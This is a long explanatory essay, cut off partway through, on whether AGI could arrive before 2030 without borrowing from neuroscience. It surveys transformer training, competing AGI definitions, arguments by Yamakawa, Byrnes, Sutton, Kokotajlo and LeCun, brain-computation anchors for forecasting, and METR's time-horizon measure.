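# Whether AGI could arrive before 2030 without reference to the brain

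## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that would match people at nearly any task they can do by thinking, including tasks its builders never foresaw. This breadth would distinguish it from the programs that have long beaten people at single tasks such as chess. The closest systems so far are large language models, which are neural networks that have billions of adjustable numbers and learn from enormous quantities of text. Their fast progress has led many forecasters to expect AGI before 2030.

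The companies that build these models choose designs by what works in training and testing, and seldom by findings about how brains are organised. If AGI arrived soon by this route, people would have made a general intelligence without first understanding the only natural one they know. Hardly anyone thinks it impossible that this could happen before 2030, so the question here is how likely it is, and on what evidence.

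The answer matters to researchers who model AGI on the brain. Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, argues that AGI designers can choose from a vast number of combinations of mechanisms, and that considering only designs that resemble the brain would narrow the search and bring AGI sooner. If someone else builds AGI first by other means, brain-inspired programmes will need a reason other than speed. Their leaders have to plan years of work before they know whether that will happen.

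### How a large model is made

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Numbers representing the input pass through many layers, each of which multiplies them by adjustable weights, called parameters, and adds up the products. Nearly all current large models use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a list of numbers. An operation called attention scores the earlier tokens for their relevance to the current one, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and blends the tokens' numbers in those proportions. The numbers for a pronoun can thus include information from a noun many sentences back.

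Pretraining sets the parameters. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then uses backpropagation to work out how each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts each one slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training reduces the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next token. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that average. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens.

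The scale of this stage has grown quickly. *When Brain-inspired AI Meets AGI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of text, while its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 570 gigabytes. Engineers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token, which gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

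A pretrained model continues text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and complete tasks, largely through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rewards the better ones, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make similar attempts more likely. For ChatGPT, the reward came from people's judgements of the answers. In mathematics and programming, software can often determine the reward by checking the final result or running the code against tests, so training can continue as long as there are problems with checkable answers.

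Developers can also use extra computation while the model is answering. The model writes out its working at length before it replies, and may try an approach, abandon it and check a sum. The improvement comes from this longer calculation, since the model's parameters don't change. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis named pretraining, post-training (the stage that includes reinforcement learning) and this "thinking" as sources of continuing gains.

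Finally, a model can work as an agent. It writes a command, such as one to search the web or run a program. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads, and the model writes further commands in the same way until the job is done. An agent can keep notes and reread them, but it ordinarily cannot learn lastingly from a week's work, as a new employee would, because its parameters no longer change. Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that nobody had solved this problem of continual learning, and Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) still listed it that October as missing from AI.

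### Degrees of reference to the brain

AI developers can draw on the brain heavily, lightly or not at all. Whole brain emulation draws on it most, because it aims to build a computer model that reproduces a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain does. Yamakawa judged in 2021 that neuroscience was not ready for this and that nobody could tell when it would be. Researchers could not record a whole brain's activity at fine enough resolution in space and time, and even with a good recording they would still have to work out how processes in living tissue amount to thinking. Of the projects he lists, Nengo is the closest to whole brain emulation. It uses spiking neurons (model neurons that signal in brief pulses, like real ones) to mimic the full range of cognitive behaviour, but it does not copy any individual's brain.

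A builder can instead copy the brain's architecture, meaning its parts and connections, and leave out the chemistry of its cells. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit, takes this approach and plans to build one machine-learning module for each part of the brain.

Other builders borrow a single idea from neuroscience and can keep the rest of the network conventional. Zhao and colleagues describe an image-recognition transformer that uses the brain's core–periphery organisation, in which some regions form a densely connected core and others a sparsely connected periphery.

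The brain may also serve merely as proof that general intelligence is possible. Hassabis uses it so in the interview *Why AGI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, where he calls it "the only existence proof we have". A proof of this sort tells a builder that there is something to find and leaves the method open. (In practice his company has gone somewhat further. Yamakawa describes DeepMind as referring to the brain at a fairly high level of abstraction.)

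A builder can also ignore the brain. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. A team could keep only the changes that lower perplexity without knowing anything about neurons.

Transformer-based models belong close to this last position, though they retain some older ideas borrowed from the brain. *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grants that neural networks are loosely inspired by the brain but points out that transformers perform well without human-like learning. It infers that strictly brain-based processes are not inherently necessary for AGI. This is a little hasty, because the paper's scale put systems like ChatGPT and Gemini at "Emerging AGI", the lowest level, as noted in a list of definitions by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The success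 of these systems showed that brain-like learning was unnecessary for what they could already do, but it didn't settle whether the higher levels require it.

"Attention" is a term from psychology, but engineers added the mechanism to translation networks in 2014 to avoid squeezing a whole sentence into one list of fixed length. The transformer's inventors kept attention and dropped the older machinery around it because the result translated better and trained faster on parallel hardware. Some researchers would place transformers nearer to the brain. Zhao and colleagues trace attention to the way people select what matters from their surroundings, and Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) hold that attention and pretraining mirror processes in the cortex and in memory. But a mechanism can resemble something in the brain even if nobody looked there for it.

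### Old debts to neuroscience

Early neural networks did borrow from neuroscience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the first mathematical neuron, a unit that switches on when its inputs pass a threshold. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron improved on it by learning from data. According to Zhao and colleagues, he drew on Donald Hebb's theory that connections between brain cells strengthen with use. Convolutional networks, for many years the standard tool for images, go back to work by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found in the 1960s that some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges and their orientation, while others further along respond to more complex features. The networks have a similar hierarchy of layers.

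Zhao and colleagues also count backpropagation as brain-inspired, which is more doubtful. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, and neuroscientists have long disputed whether a brain could do anything like it.

In reinforcement learning, computer science borrowed from psychology, and neuroscience later borrowed from computer science. Psychologists studied how animals learn from reward, and computer scientists gave the idea a mathematical form. In actor-critic learning, one form of reinforcement learning, one component chooses actions and another predicts the reward to come. After each step the system computes an error, *δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*), which is the reward received plus the discounted prediction from the new situation, minus the prediction from the old one. A positive error means that things went better than predicted. The system uses the error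 to adjust both components. Yamakawa uses this as his example of matching anatomy to function. In the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, the dopamine signal corresponds to *δ*. Computer scientists had the formula before neuroscientists recognised it in dopamine recordings in the 1990s.

Between the 1940s and the 1990s, AI borrowed a few drastically simplified ideas from neuroscience, and engineers have since developed them independently. Neuroscientists have meanwhile learned a great deal about cell types, dendrites and sleep, but very little of it has changed the design of transformers. If we discarded every neuroscience finding since 2000, it is hard to see what a large AI company would have to change in its next training run. This borrowing matters to the historical question of whether AI could have started without neuroscience, but a forecast about the next few years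 does not depend on the answer.

The boundary may become harder to draw if the laboratories start working seriously on memory. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg, the company's chief AGI scientist, suggests addressing the lack of continual learning with a system that keeps new information in a store, which he likens to episodic memory, and later trains that information into the underlying model. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that models should keep only what is important, as the brain does. Engineers are borrowing an idea if they build such a store from what neuroscientists know about memory, but not if they build it because it raises test scores and name it after the brain later. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which happened.

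### What counts as AGI

Legg says in the same Google DeepMind interview that he often finds people who disagree about the date of AGI are using different definitions. Most definitions measure AI against people without requiring that it work as people do. An exception is Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security, which described AI that would rival the human brain "in complexity and speed". *Levels of AGI* objects to that clause because it concerns how a system works as well as what it can do. *A Definition of AGI* is more typical, setting the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It borrows its measuring scheme from a theory of human cognition but does not restrict how the system is built.

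In the Google DeepMind interview, Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least every kind of mental task an ordinary person can usually do. He chose this level because many people would fail to meet a higher one. To test a system, he would first give it a large collection of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and disqualify it if it failed any of them. A team with full access to the system's internals would then spend a month or more looking for an ordinary cognitive task it could not do. If they found none, it would qualify. His "full AGI" must also be capable of extraordinary feats, such as developing new physical theories and composing great symphonies.

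An earlier wording of Legg's required better than typical human performance on "virtually all" such tasks. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that this moved the goalposts from what he and Legg had discussed in public the year before. The two-stage test answers part of the complaint by replacing "virtually all" tasks with all those a determined team can find, but it still uses typical human performance as the standard.

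Hassabis sets a much higher standard, telling Kantrowitz that AGI means every cognitive capability humans have, up to inventing something like general relativity or a new genre of art. He also included physical intelligence of the kind athletes show. Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a later profile, describes his standard as the full cognitive range of the human brain. Kantrowitz suggested that many would call such a system superintelligent. Hassabis replied that these abilities are within human range because individual humans have done these things. But no one person has done all of them, so a single system that could do so would be more capable than any individual who ever lived.

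OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by work rather than cognition, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans". *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 place less emphasis on AGI than the charter did.

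Forecasters need criteria that let someone judge whether AGI has arrived. The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions with such criteria. To count as "weakly general", an AI must pass a text-only Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen. The other question, about the first "general" AI, requires a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and sound, do well on broad examinations of knowledge, solve programming problems and, given a suitable robot body, assemble a model car from instructions.

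The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets the most carefully specified economic bar. A commercially available system must "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", judged by performance in 2025 and across all sectors. It must do so "on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform", and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Respondents estimated when more than half of the institute's panel would agree that such a system exists, so their forecasts are partly forecasts of expert opinion. A footnote gives a different definition, under which AI must beat the top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. The institute prints the first, itemised version beside its results.

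A hypothetical system goes on sale in 2029. It outperforms the 90th-percentile practitioner on 92% of the tasks in each office profession, and costs three times as much as a human. It passes all four of Metaculus's tests for weakly general AI. It has never produced a new scientific theory, and it cannot control a robot well enough to build anything. After six weeks, testers also find that it often misjudges which of two cars is larger when a photograph shows them at different distances.

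| Definition | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's minimal AGI | Fails | Most people can compare the two cars |
| Legg's full AGI | Fails | The cars again, and no new theories |
| Hassabis's AGI | Fails | No new theories and no physical skill |
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | Whether office work makes up "most" valuable work |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Passes | All four tests are within its reach |
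| Metaculus, general | Fails | It cannot assemble the model car |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Passes, once the panel agrees | 92% of tasks at three times the cost |

The definitions have no clear order of difficulty. "Minimal" AGI, despite its name, allows no ordinary failures, whereas the institute's definition requires near-elite performance but on only nine-tenths of the tasks. The institute's definition also depends on price. If the same system cost six times as much as human labour, it would no longer qualify, even with the same abilities, and a cheaper chip could make it AGI again the following year.

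## Arguments about whether AGI needs the brain

The claim that AGI needs the brain can mean that a machine must work as a brain does to be generally intelligent, or that developers must study the brain to find a working design in reasonable time. Nearly everyone who argues for the brain means the second. That is also the claim that matters for 2030, since developers might be able to build AGI without neuroscience but need until 2060 to do it.

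### Narrowing the search

Yamakawa argued as follows in 2021:

1. An AGI will have to combine many computational mechanisms, and there are too many possible combinations to search.
2. The brain is a working example of general intelligence.
3. Developers who consider only brain-like combinations will therefore reach AGI sooner.

The number of possible designs does grow quickly. If an AGI had 20 modules and a developer could choose among ten mechanisms for each, there would be 10²⁰ designs before counting the ways to connect the modules. Twenty modules have 380 possible one-way connections, each either present or absent, which multiplies the total by about 10¹¹⁴.

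But a large space is only a problem if it has to be searched blindly. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters have far more possible settings than that, and training found a useful one because backpropagation computes at every step how to reduce the error. Choosing an architecture is harder, since engineers have to try changes on small models and keep the ones that help. Still, the difficulty depends on how common working designs are, which a single example can't show, and on whether a partly working design gives hints of a better one. The transformer has also weakened the first premise, because it gets a wide range of abilities from one kind of layer, repeated many times.

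Yamakawa accepted that machines could explore the design space themselves, and objected only that the computing power was hard to obtain "for the time being". His argument has therefore weakened as computing power has grown.

Designers who refer to the brain also have to search among possible designs. Yamakawa reports that neuroscientists have described operating principles for only a few regions. For the others, his method has designers think of as many ways as they can to divide a region's function among its known circuits, reject those that conflict with neuroscience, psychology or evolution, and treat whatever remains as a hypothesis. The anatomical data are mainly human for the neocortex but include a good deal from other primates and rodents for other regions. He accepts that something may still be missing once all the parts run together.

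If progress with other designs stopped, it would be sensible to try designs similar to the brain next, since the brain is known to work. But this argument is no reason to expect progress to stop, and Yamakawa never claimed that machines must obey biological constraints.

### An algorithm like the brain's

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AGI safety at the Astera Institute, makes a bolder claim. He expects AGI to come from a learning algorithm like the brain's, and doubts that large language models will ever get there. His essays since 2022 contain roughly this argument:

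1. Most of the brain, including the cortex, starts life with almost no useful knowledge and learns from scratch.
2. The algorithm by which it learns is far simpler than an adult brain, just as a training program is far shorter than the list of parameters it produces.
3. With this algorithm, human beings invented language, farming and science with nobody to imitate.
4. Large language models owe their abilities mainly to imitating what people had already written, and their parameters stop changing when training ends.
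5. AGI therefore awaits the discovery of an algorithm that learns as the brain does.

Neuroscientists dispute the first premise. Anthony Zador, for example, argued in 2019 that animals are born with much of their ability wired in, because evolution has encoded it in the genome. If he is right, a simple learning algorithm would leave out much of what makes brains work. Two prominent arguments for learning from the brain therefore differ on what there is to learn.

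The comparison between human history and language models is also uneven. Billions of people took many thousands of years to invent everything from language to science, and nobody has given a population of AI systems a comparable chance. Reinforcement learning also takes models beyond imitation, since a model can find and keep solutions that no person wrote down. Byrnes's argument about lasting learning is stronger. Human inventors' brains change as they make discoveries, whereas a deployed model's discoveries usually survive only as notes.

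Even if Byrnes is right that AGI needs a brain-like algorithm, developers might not need neuroscience to find it. "Brain-like" describes the finished algorithm, and he allows that machine-learning researchers could discover it independently. That is more plausible if the algorithm is as simple as he thinks. His argument counts against language models as a route to AGI, but it gives little reason to expect AGI late, because someone could find the algorithm next year or in forty years.

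### Animals before language

In 2023 Zador and more than twenty co-authors, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, published a paper calling for research in "NeuroAI". They note that AI does well at language and games but badly at things any animal can do, such as moving through an unfamiliar place and coping with surprises. Animals acquired these skills over some 500 million years of evolution, while language is very recent. They argue that the newer abilities rest on the older ones, so a machine with an animal's competence would be most of the way to human intelligence, and that researchers should turn to neuroscience to learn how animals do it. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave like its living counterpart.

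The argument's weak step is the inference that engineers must build abilities in the order in which those abilities evolved. Language models write competent essays and computer programs without first acquiring a mouse's skills. Someone could reply that their competence is superficial because they skipped those skills, but that claim would need evidence from tests of the models, because evolutionary history can't show it.

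The strength of the argument also depends on the definition of AGI. It is much stronger against Hassabis's standard, which includes an athlete's physical intelligence, than against the Forecasting Research Institute's, which counts only non-physical work. The paper is a call for research funding and for training people in both fields, and one can accept its advice while thinking AGI will arrive first.

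### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument that AGI does not need the brain is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton observes that over 70 years of AI research, researchers have tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first but later stops helping and even gets in the way. The breakthrough, he says, then comes from a rival method that uses more computation for search or learning. He concludes that developers should build in only general methods of discovery and leave the system to find everything else.

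The first example in Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is chess. Most researchers in the field had tried to use human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a program relying on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, statistical methods that did much more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

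It isn't obvious that this lesson applies to neuroscience. Sutton argues against building in "how we think we think", meaning introspection and expert knowledge, and recordings from neurons are neither. In his vision example, he says that modern networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance, but convolution goes back to Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex. That idea from the brain remained in use because it worked better with more computation, and a learning rule borrowed from the brain could do the same. A fixed plan of modules copied from anatomy looks more like the hand-built structure that Sutton warns against, although Yamakawa's modules would at least learn their contents.

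Sutton also chose his examples knowing which methods had succeeded, and he did not count cases in which built-in knowledge kept helping. In September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Richard Sutton* whether the lesson would still hold after AGI. Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years. He also gives no date for his "long run", so someone could accept the whole essay and still think that the scalable method that leads to AGI will appear in 2045.

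### Birds and aeroplanes

Many people doubt that AGI is near because brains are so much more intricate than artificial networks. *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, an article from the software research company Galois, lists several such differences. For example, real neurons grow new connections as they learn, and a single one can compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A single artificial threshold unit cannot do this, but three together can. The finding therefore shows that a real neuron can do the work of several artificial ones, but leaves open whether artificial networks lack anything essential.

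Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), objects to this whole pattern of reasoning:

1. Evolution makes organs complex, efficient and hard to understand, even when a simple, wasteful design would do the job.
2. The brain would therefore look as it does even if a simple network ten times its size could match it.
3. So the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AGI is hard to build.

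He gives several reasons for the first premise. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times longer would expose a young animal to predators for much longer. Evolution was already testing millions of individuals over millions of generations, so it could find intricate savings without extra testing.

The conclusion follows by Bayes' theorem. Observing a complex brain multiplies the odds that AGI is hard by the ratio P(complex brain | AGI is hard) / P(complex brain | AGI is easy). If these probabilities were 0.99 and 0.95, the ratio would be about 1.04, and someone who thought there was a 50% chance that AGI is hard would raise that to about 51%.

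Kokotajlo does leave room for better objections. A critic has to show that AGI requires some property of the brain, and also that developers won't soon work out how to provide it once networks are large enough and train for long enough. He sketches such a case for data efficiency. Running a company or designing a chip offers few examples to learn from, and a slow learner's skills would be out of date before it had mastered the job. Larger networks do learn from less data, but perhaps not enough less. He finds this a good argument and still does not accept it, because in 1895 somebody could have made an equally plausible one about the energy efficiency of birds. (Byrnes thinks that some existing methods outside deep learning, such as probabilistic programming, already learn as efficiently as people.)

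Kokotajlo also uses flight as positive evidence. He and a research assistant collected figures for engines and plotted their power per unit of weight over time. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure. He infers that progress in engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, and that insight and experiment determined who invented it. By analogy, AGI might come within a few years of computers that can train a network as big as the brain for as long as a human lifetime.

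This is a single case, and Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence. His data were incomplete, and some of the steam-engine points used the weight of the whole locomotive. A more serious problem is that physics guarantees that engine power matters in flight, because an aircraft of any design must produce enough power to stay up. Kokotajlo says in a footnote that he has not argued that size and training time are the corresponding quantities in AI.

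The forum post *brains planes blimps and algorithms* uses the history of flight to argue in favour of the brain. The Wright brothers studied birds for a long time, helped to develop simple models of lift, tested them in wind tunnels and kept the wing while dropping the feathers and the flapping. On this account, they borrowed one idea from nature, so it is hard to say they did without nature altogether. Kokotajlo answers that with engines a hundred times more powerful for their weight, people could have flown in crude machines with rotors without any such insight. That is probably true, but flight would then have had to wait until such engines appeared.

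Robotics is a less encouraging precedent. Electric motors have long delivered more power for their weight than muscle, but robots still can't climb and leap like squirrels. Matching muscle on power for weight left decades of work on control. Kokotajlo asks for a thorough study of attempts to build things that nature had already built. Until somebody does one, flight and robotics roughly offset each other as evidence.

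Galois draws a similar comparison with cars, whose designers did not need to understand horse physiology, and concedes that AGI might come from networks very unlike the brain. In the next paragraph it asserts that theories of how neural circuits produce intelligence are "essential to the development of AGI", without first explaining why AGI should differ from the car in this respect.

### Doubts about language models

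Some prominent critics of language models, most clearly Sutton, do not recommend copying the brain. Sutton told Patel in 2025 that language models mimic people and so have no goal of their own. A model that only predicts text receives no signal from the world that its answer was right, and it does not change its parameters when events turn out differently. Patel objected that models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they could evidently learn to pursue goals through reinforcement learning. Sutton answered that mathematics resembles planning with known rules, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

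Sutton himself gives a mixed answer on whether language models follow the bitter lesson. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he counts them as a positive example because they made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation, and as a negative one because they depend on a finite stock of human writing. He credits them with 20 or 25 per cent of intelligence. In July 2026 he told a conference in China that learning from human data had reached its limit (金, 2026, *强化学习之父*). But even if good text has run out, models can keep learning from problems whose answers software can check.

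Sutton largely accepts this. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he describes discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones, and says that purely generative models lack the evaluation. Yet his list of systems capable of "true creativity and true discovery" includes AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and the programming agent Claude Code, which is a language model with tools and tests around it. His criticism of purely generative models therefore does not apply to the systems that AI companies now build, except where nobody can specify a test for success.

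Sutton's objection about continual learning does carry over. If a developer updates a network on one new example at a time, the changes damage what it had already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ordinary training changes a parameter *w* by −*α* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and the developer typically sets the step size *α*. Sutton proposes giving each parameter its own *α*, which the system also learns. Most would be tiny, so a new example would change only the parts of the network relevant to it. A second method, continual backpropagation, keeps adding units with random weights, because a network gradually loses the variety of its initial random weights and with it the ability to learn.

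Both remedies are machine learning methods. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that animal learning was "a source of inspiration but not constraint". He thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, but he wants to match the squirrel's abilities with better algorithms. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Sutton was leaving the company Keen for a new venture, Oak Lab, which aims for real-time learning on about 20 watts. A human brain uses roughly that much power, so he has taken a power target from the brain but not its design.

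His co-founder Khurram Javed concedes that any amount of pretraining is fine and says the real disagreement is over whether models keep learning afterwards. But he thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch with the new methods, because an existing model has not learned how to learn. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compares human text to fossil fuels, which were not renewable but did not lead civilisation to a dead end. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build the kind of successors Sutton describes.

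Someone can doubt language models without expecting AGI to arrive late. In IBM's Japanese-language article *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い* ("human-level intelligence is closer than you think"), Sutton gives human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance within fifteen. He gave these odds in the year he received the Turing Award, and insisted that breakthroughs were still needed.

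The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture is a bet against today's AI models* lists LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, with Sutton among those who consider language models a dead end. One of LeCun's arguments is that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of introducing an error, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is less than 1% when *e* is 1% and *n* is 500. But the formula assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake, and models that write out their working often detect an error and go back.

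LeCun also compares the amount of data that children and language models learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At 2 megabytes a second, the optic nerves would have carried about 10¹⁴ bytes in that time, roughly the size of a large language model's entire training text. LeCun concludes that text contains too little information for learning how the world works. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of what the eye sends is repetitive and children born blind still develop general intelligence.

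LeCun proposes a network that learns from video by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next, rather than every pixel, and uses those predictions to plan. Although its parts have names like "actor" and "critic", and LeCun signed the NeuroAI paper, he mainly uses animals to identify abilities that AI lacks, as Sutton does. He looks for the mechanisms behind those abilities in mathematics and experiments with networks. If language models stall, neuroscientists could then succeed, but so could engineers such as LeCun and Sutton, or the AI companies after changing their methods.

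### Using the brain to forecast other methods

Forecasters who don't expect AGI to copy the brain have still used the brain to estimate how much computation AGI might take. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published the standard estimate of the brain's computation in 2020. One of his methods starts with the synapses, the connections between neurons. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross them each second, and if imitating each signal's effect takes 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP), the brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He also derived an upper limit from physics. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase no more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance,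 given the right software, and that matching it was unlikely to require more than 10²¹.

His colleague Ajeya Cotra used such figures in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". She wanted to know how much training computation would produce transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, if developers had only the algorithms of 2020. Her lowest anchor is the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up and learns:

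10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Her highest anchor is the computation in all the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries over about a billion years of evolution, or around 10⁴¹ FLOP. She put most of her weight on anchors between this and her lowest. These assume a network that does about as much computation per second as the brain, then multiply that rate by the number of training examples and by the time it takes to find out whether an attempt succeeded. By this method, an example with feedback after eleven days takes about a million times as much compute as one with feedback after a second.

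Cotra combined the requirements with forecasts of better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets, and estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she moved her own estimate to about 2040.

AI companies passed the estimate for a human lifetime of brain computation years ago. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the result was not generally accepted as AGI. A lifetime's worth of computation was therefore not enough with the methods developers used, which counts against the view that only the total amount of computation matters.

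This objection has little effect on Cotra's forecast. She expected machines to learn less efficiently than people, so she raised the lifetime estimate, and she still gave it only about 5% of the weight. If she dropped it and shared its weight among her other hypotheses in proportion, the weight of each would grow by about a twentieth. She also had good reason to give it a low weight, because a newborn's brain already embodies the results of evolution, and the lifetime estimate leaves out the computation that evolution took to produce them.

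The total also doesn't show how developers divided the computation between network size and training data. Suppose a network had 10¹⁴ parameters, about one for each synapse in the brain, and trained on one token for every second of a 32-year life. At six FLOP per parameter per token, this would take 6 × 10²³ FLOP, only about twice as much as GPT-3, which had nearly 600 times fewer parameters but trained on 300 times more tokens. Kokotajlo's milestone was a network as large as the brain that trains for as long as a lifetime, and he deliberately left vague how to measure either. A run can therefore exceed 10²⁴ FLOP without testing what he had in mind. Byrnes would draw a different conclusion, that if the brain learns so much with 10²⁴ FLOP, the hardware is already sufficient and the missing piece is the algorithm.

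Uncertainty about the brain itself matters just as much. The range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second gives a lifetime figure of 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10²¹ FLOP per second, which Carlsmith thought unlikely, the lifetime figure is 10³⁰ FLOP.

In a 2021 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AGI, rejected basing AGI forecasts on comparisons with biology. He argued that the computation AGI requires depends on its algorithm, which nobody knows, so estimates of the brain's computation have no known relation to the amount AGI would need. The brain also runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which computers could draw that much power. He recalled that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used brain comparisons to predict that a supercomputer would reach human-level computing power around 2010. Yudkowsky thought that a discovery could bring AGI well before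 the biology-based forecasts suggested.

The comparison with watts goes too far, because networks improve predictably when developers train them with more computation, while wasted electricity brings no similar improvement. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were more useful for setting rough bounds than for picking a year. But the bounds, 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹, are 17 factors of ten apart. If training computation, adjusted for better algorithms, grew tenfold every two years, crossing that range would take 34 years.

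## Tests of what large models can do

Comparisons with the brain's computation leave the date of AGI uncertain by decades, so forecasters have increasingly turned to tests of the models themselves. Such tests can rule out AGI more easily than they can confirm it. A system is not a minimal AGI, in Legg's sense, if it always fails even one ordinary task, but passing a hundred tests does not show how it would do on untested tasks. Many people shortened their timelines mainly because of how fast the scores rose.

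### Timing people and models

Forecasters rely most on a measure from METR called the time horizon. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AGI forecasts, has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Nathan Witkin notes this in *Against the METR graph* before criticising the measure at length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon expresses difficulty in human hours, not the time a model spends working, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

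METR starts with tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check. The shortest take a person a few seconds. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of the longest, which is to write code that matches incoming payments across currencies and time zones without processing any of them twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and he says human experts take nearly 24 hours on average.

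METR next times how long people take to do the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it estimates the length.

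METR then connects a model to software that lets it run commands, and fixes avoidable failures on a small practice set. On the main set, the model makes six separate attempts at each task. Reviewers check suspicious successes, and METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. One way to write the curve is

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)ᵇ

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the task's length for a person, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even. The 80% horizon is the length at which the odds are four to one.

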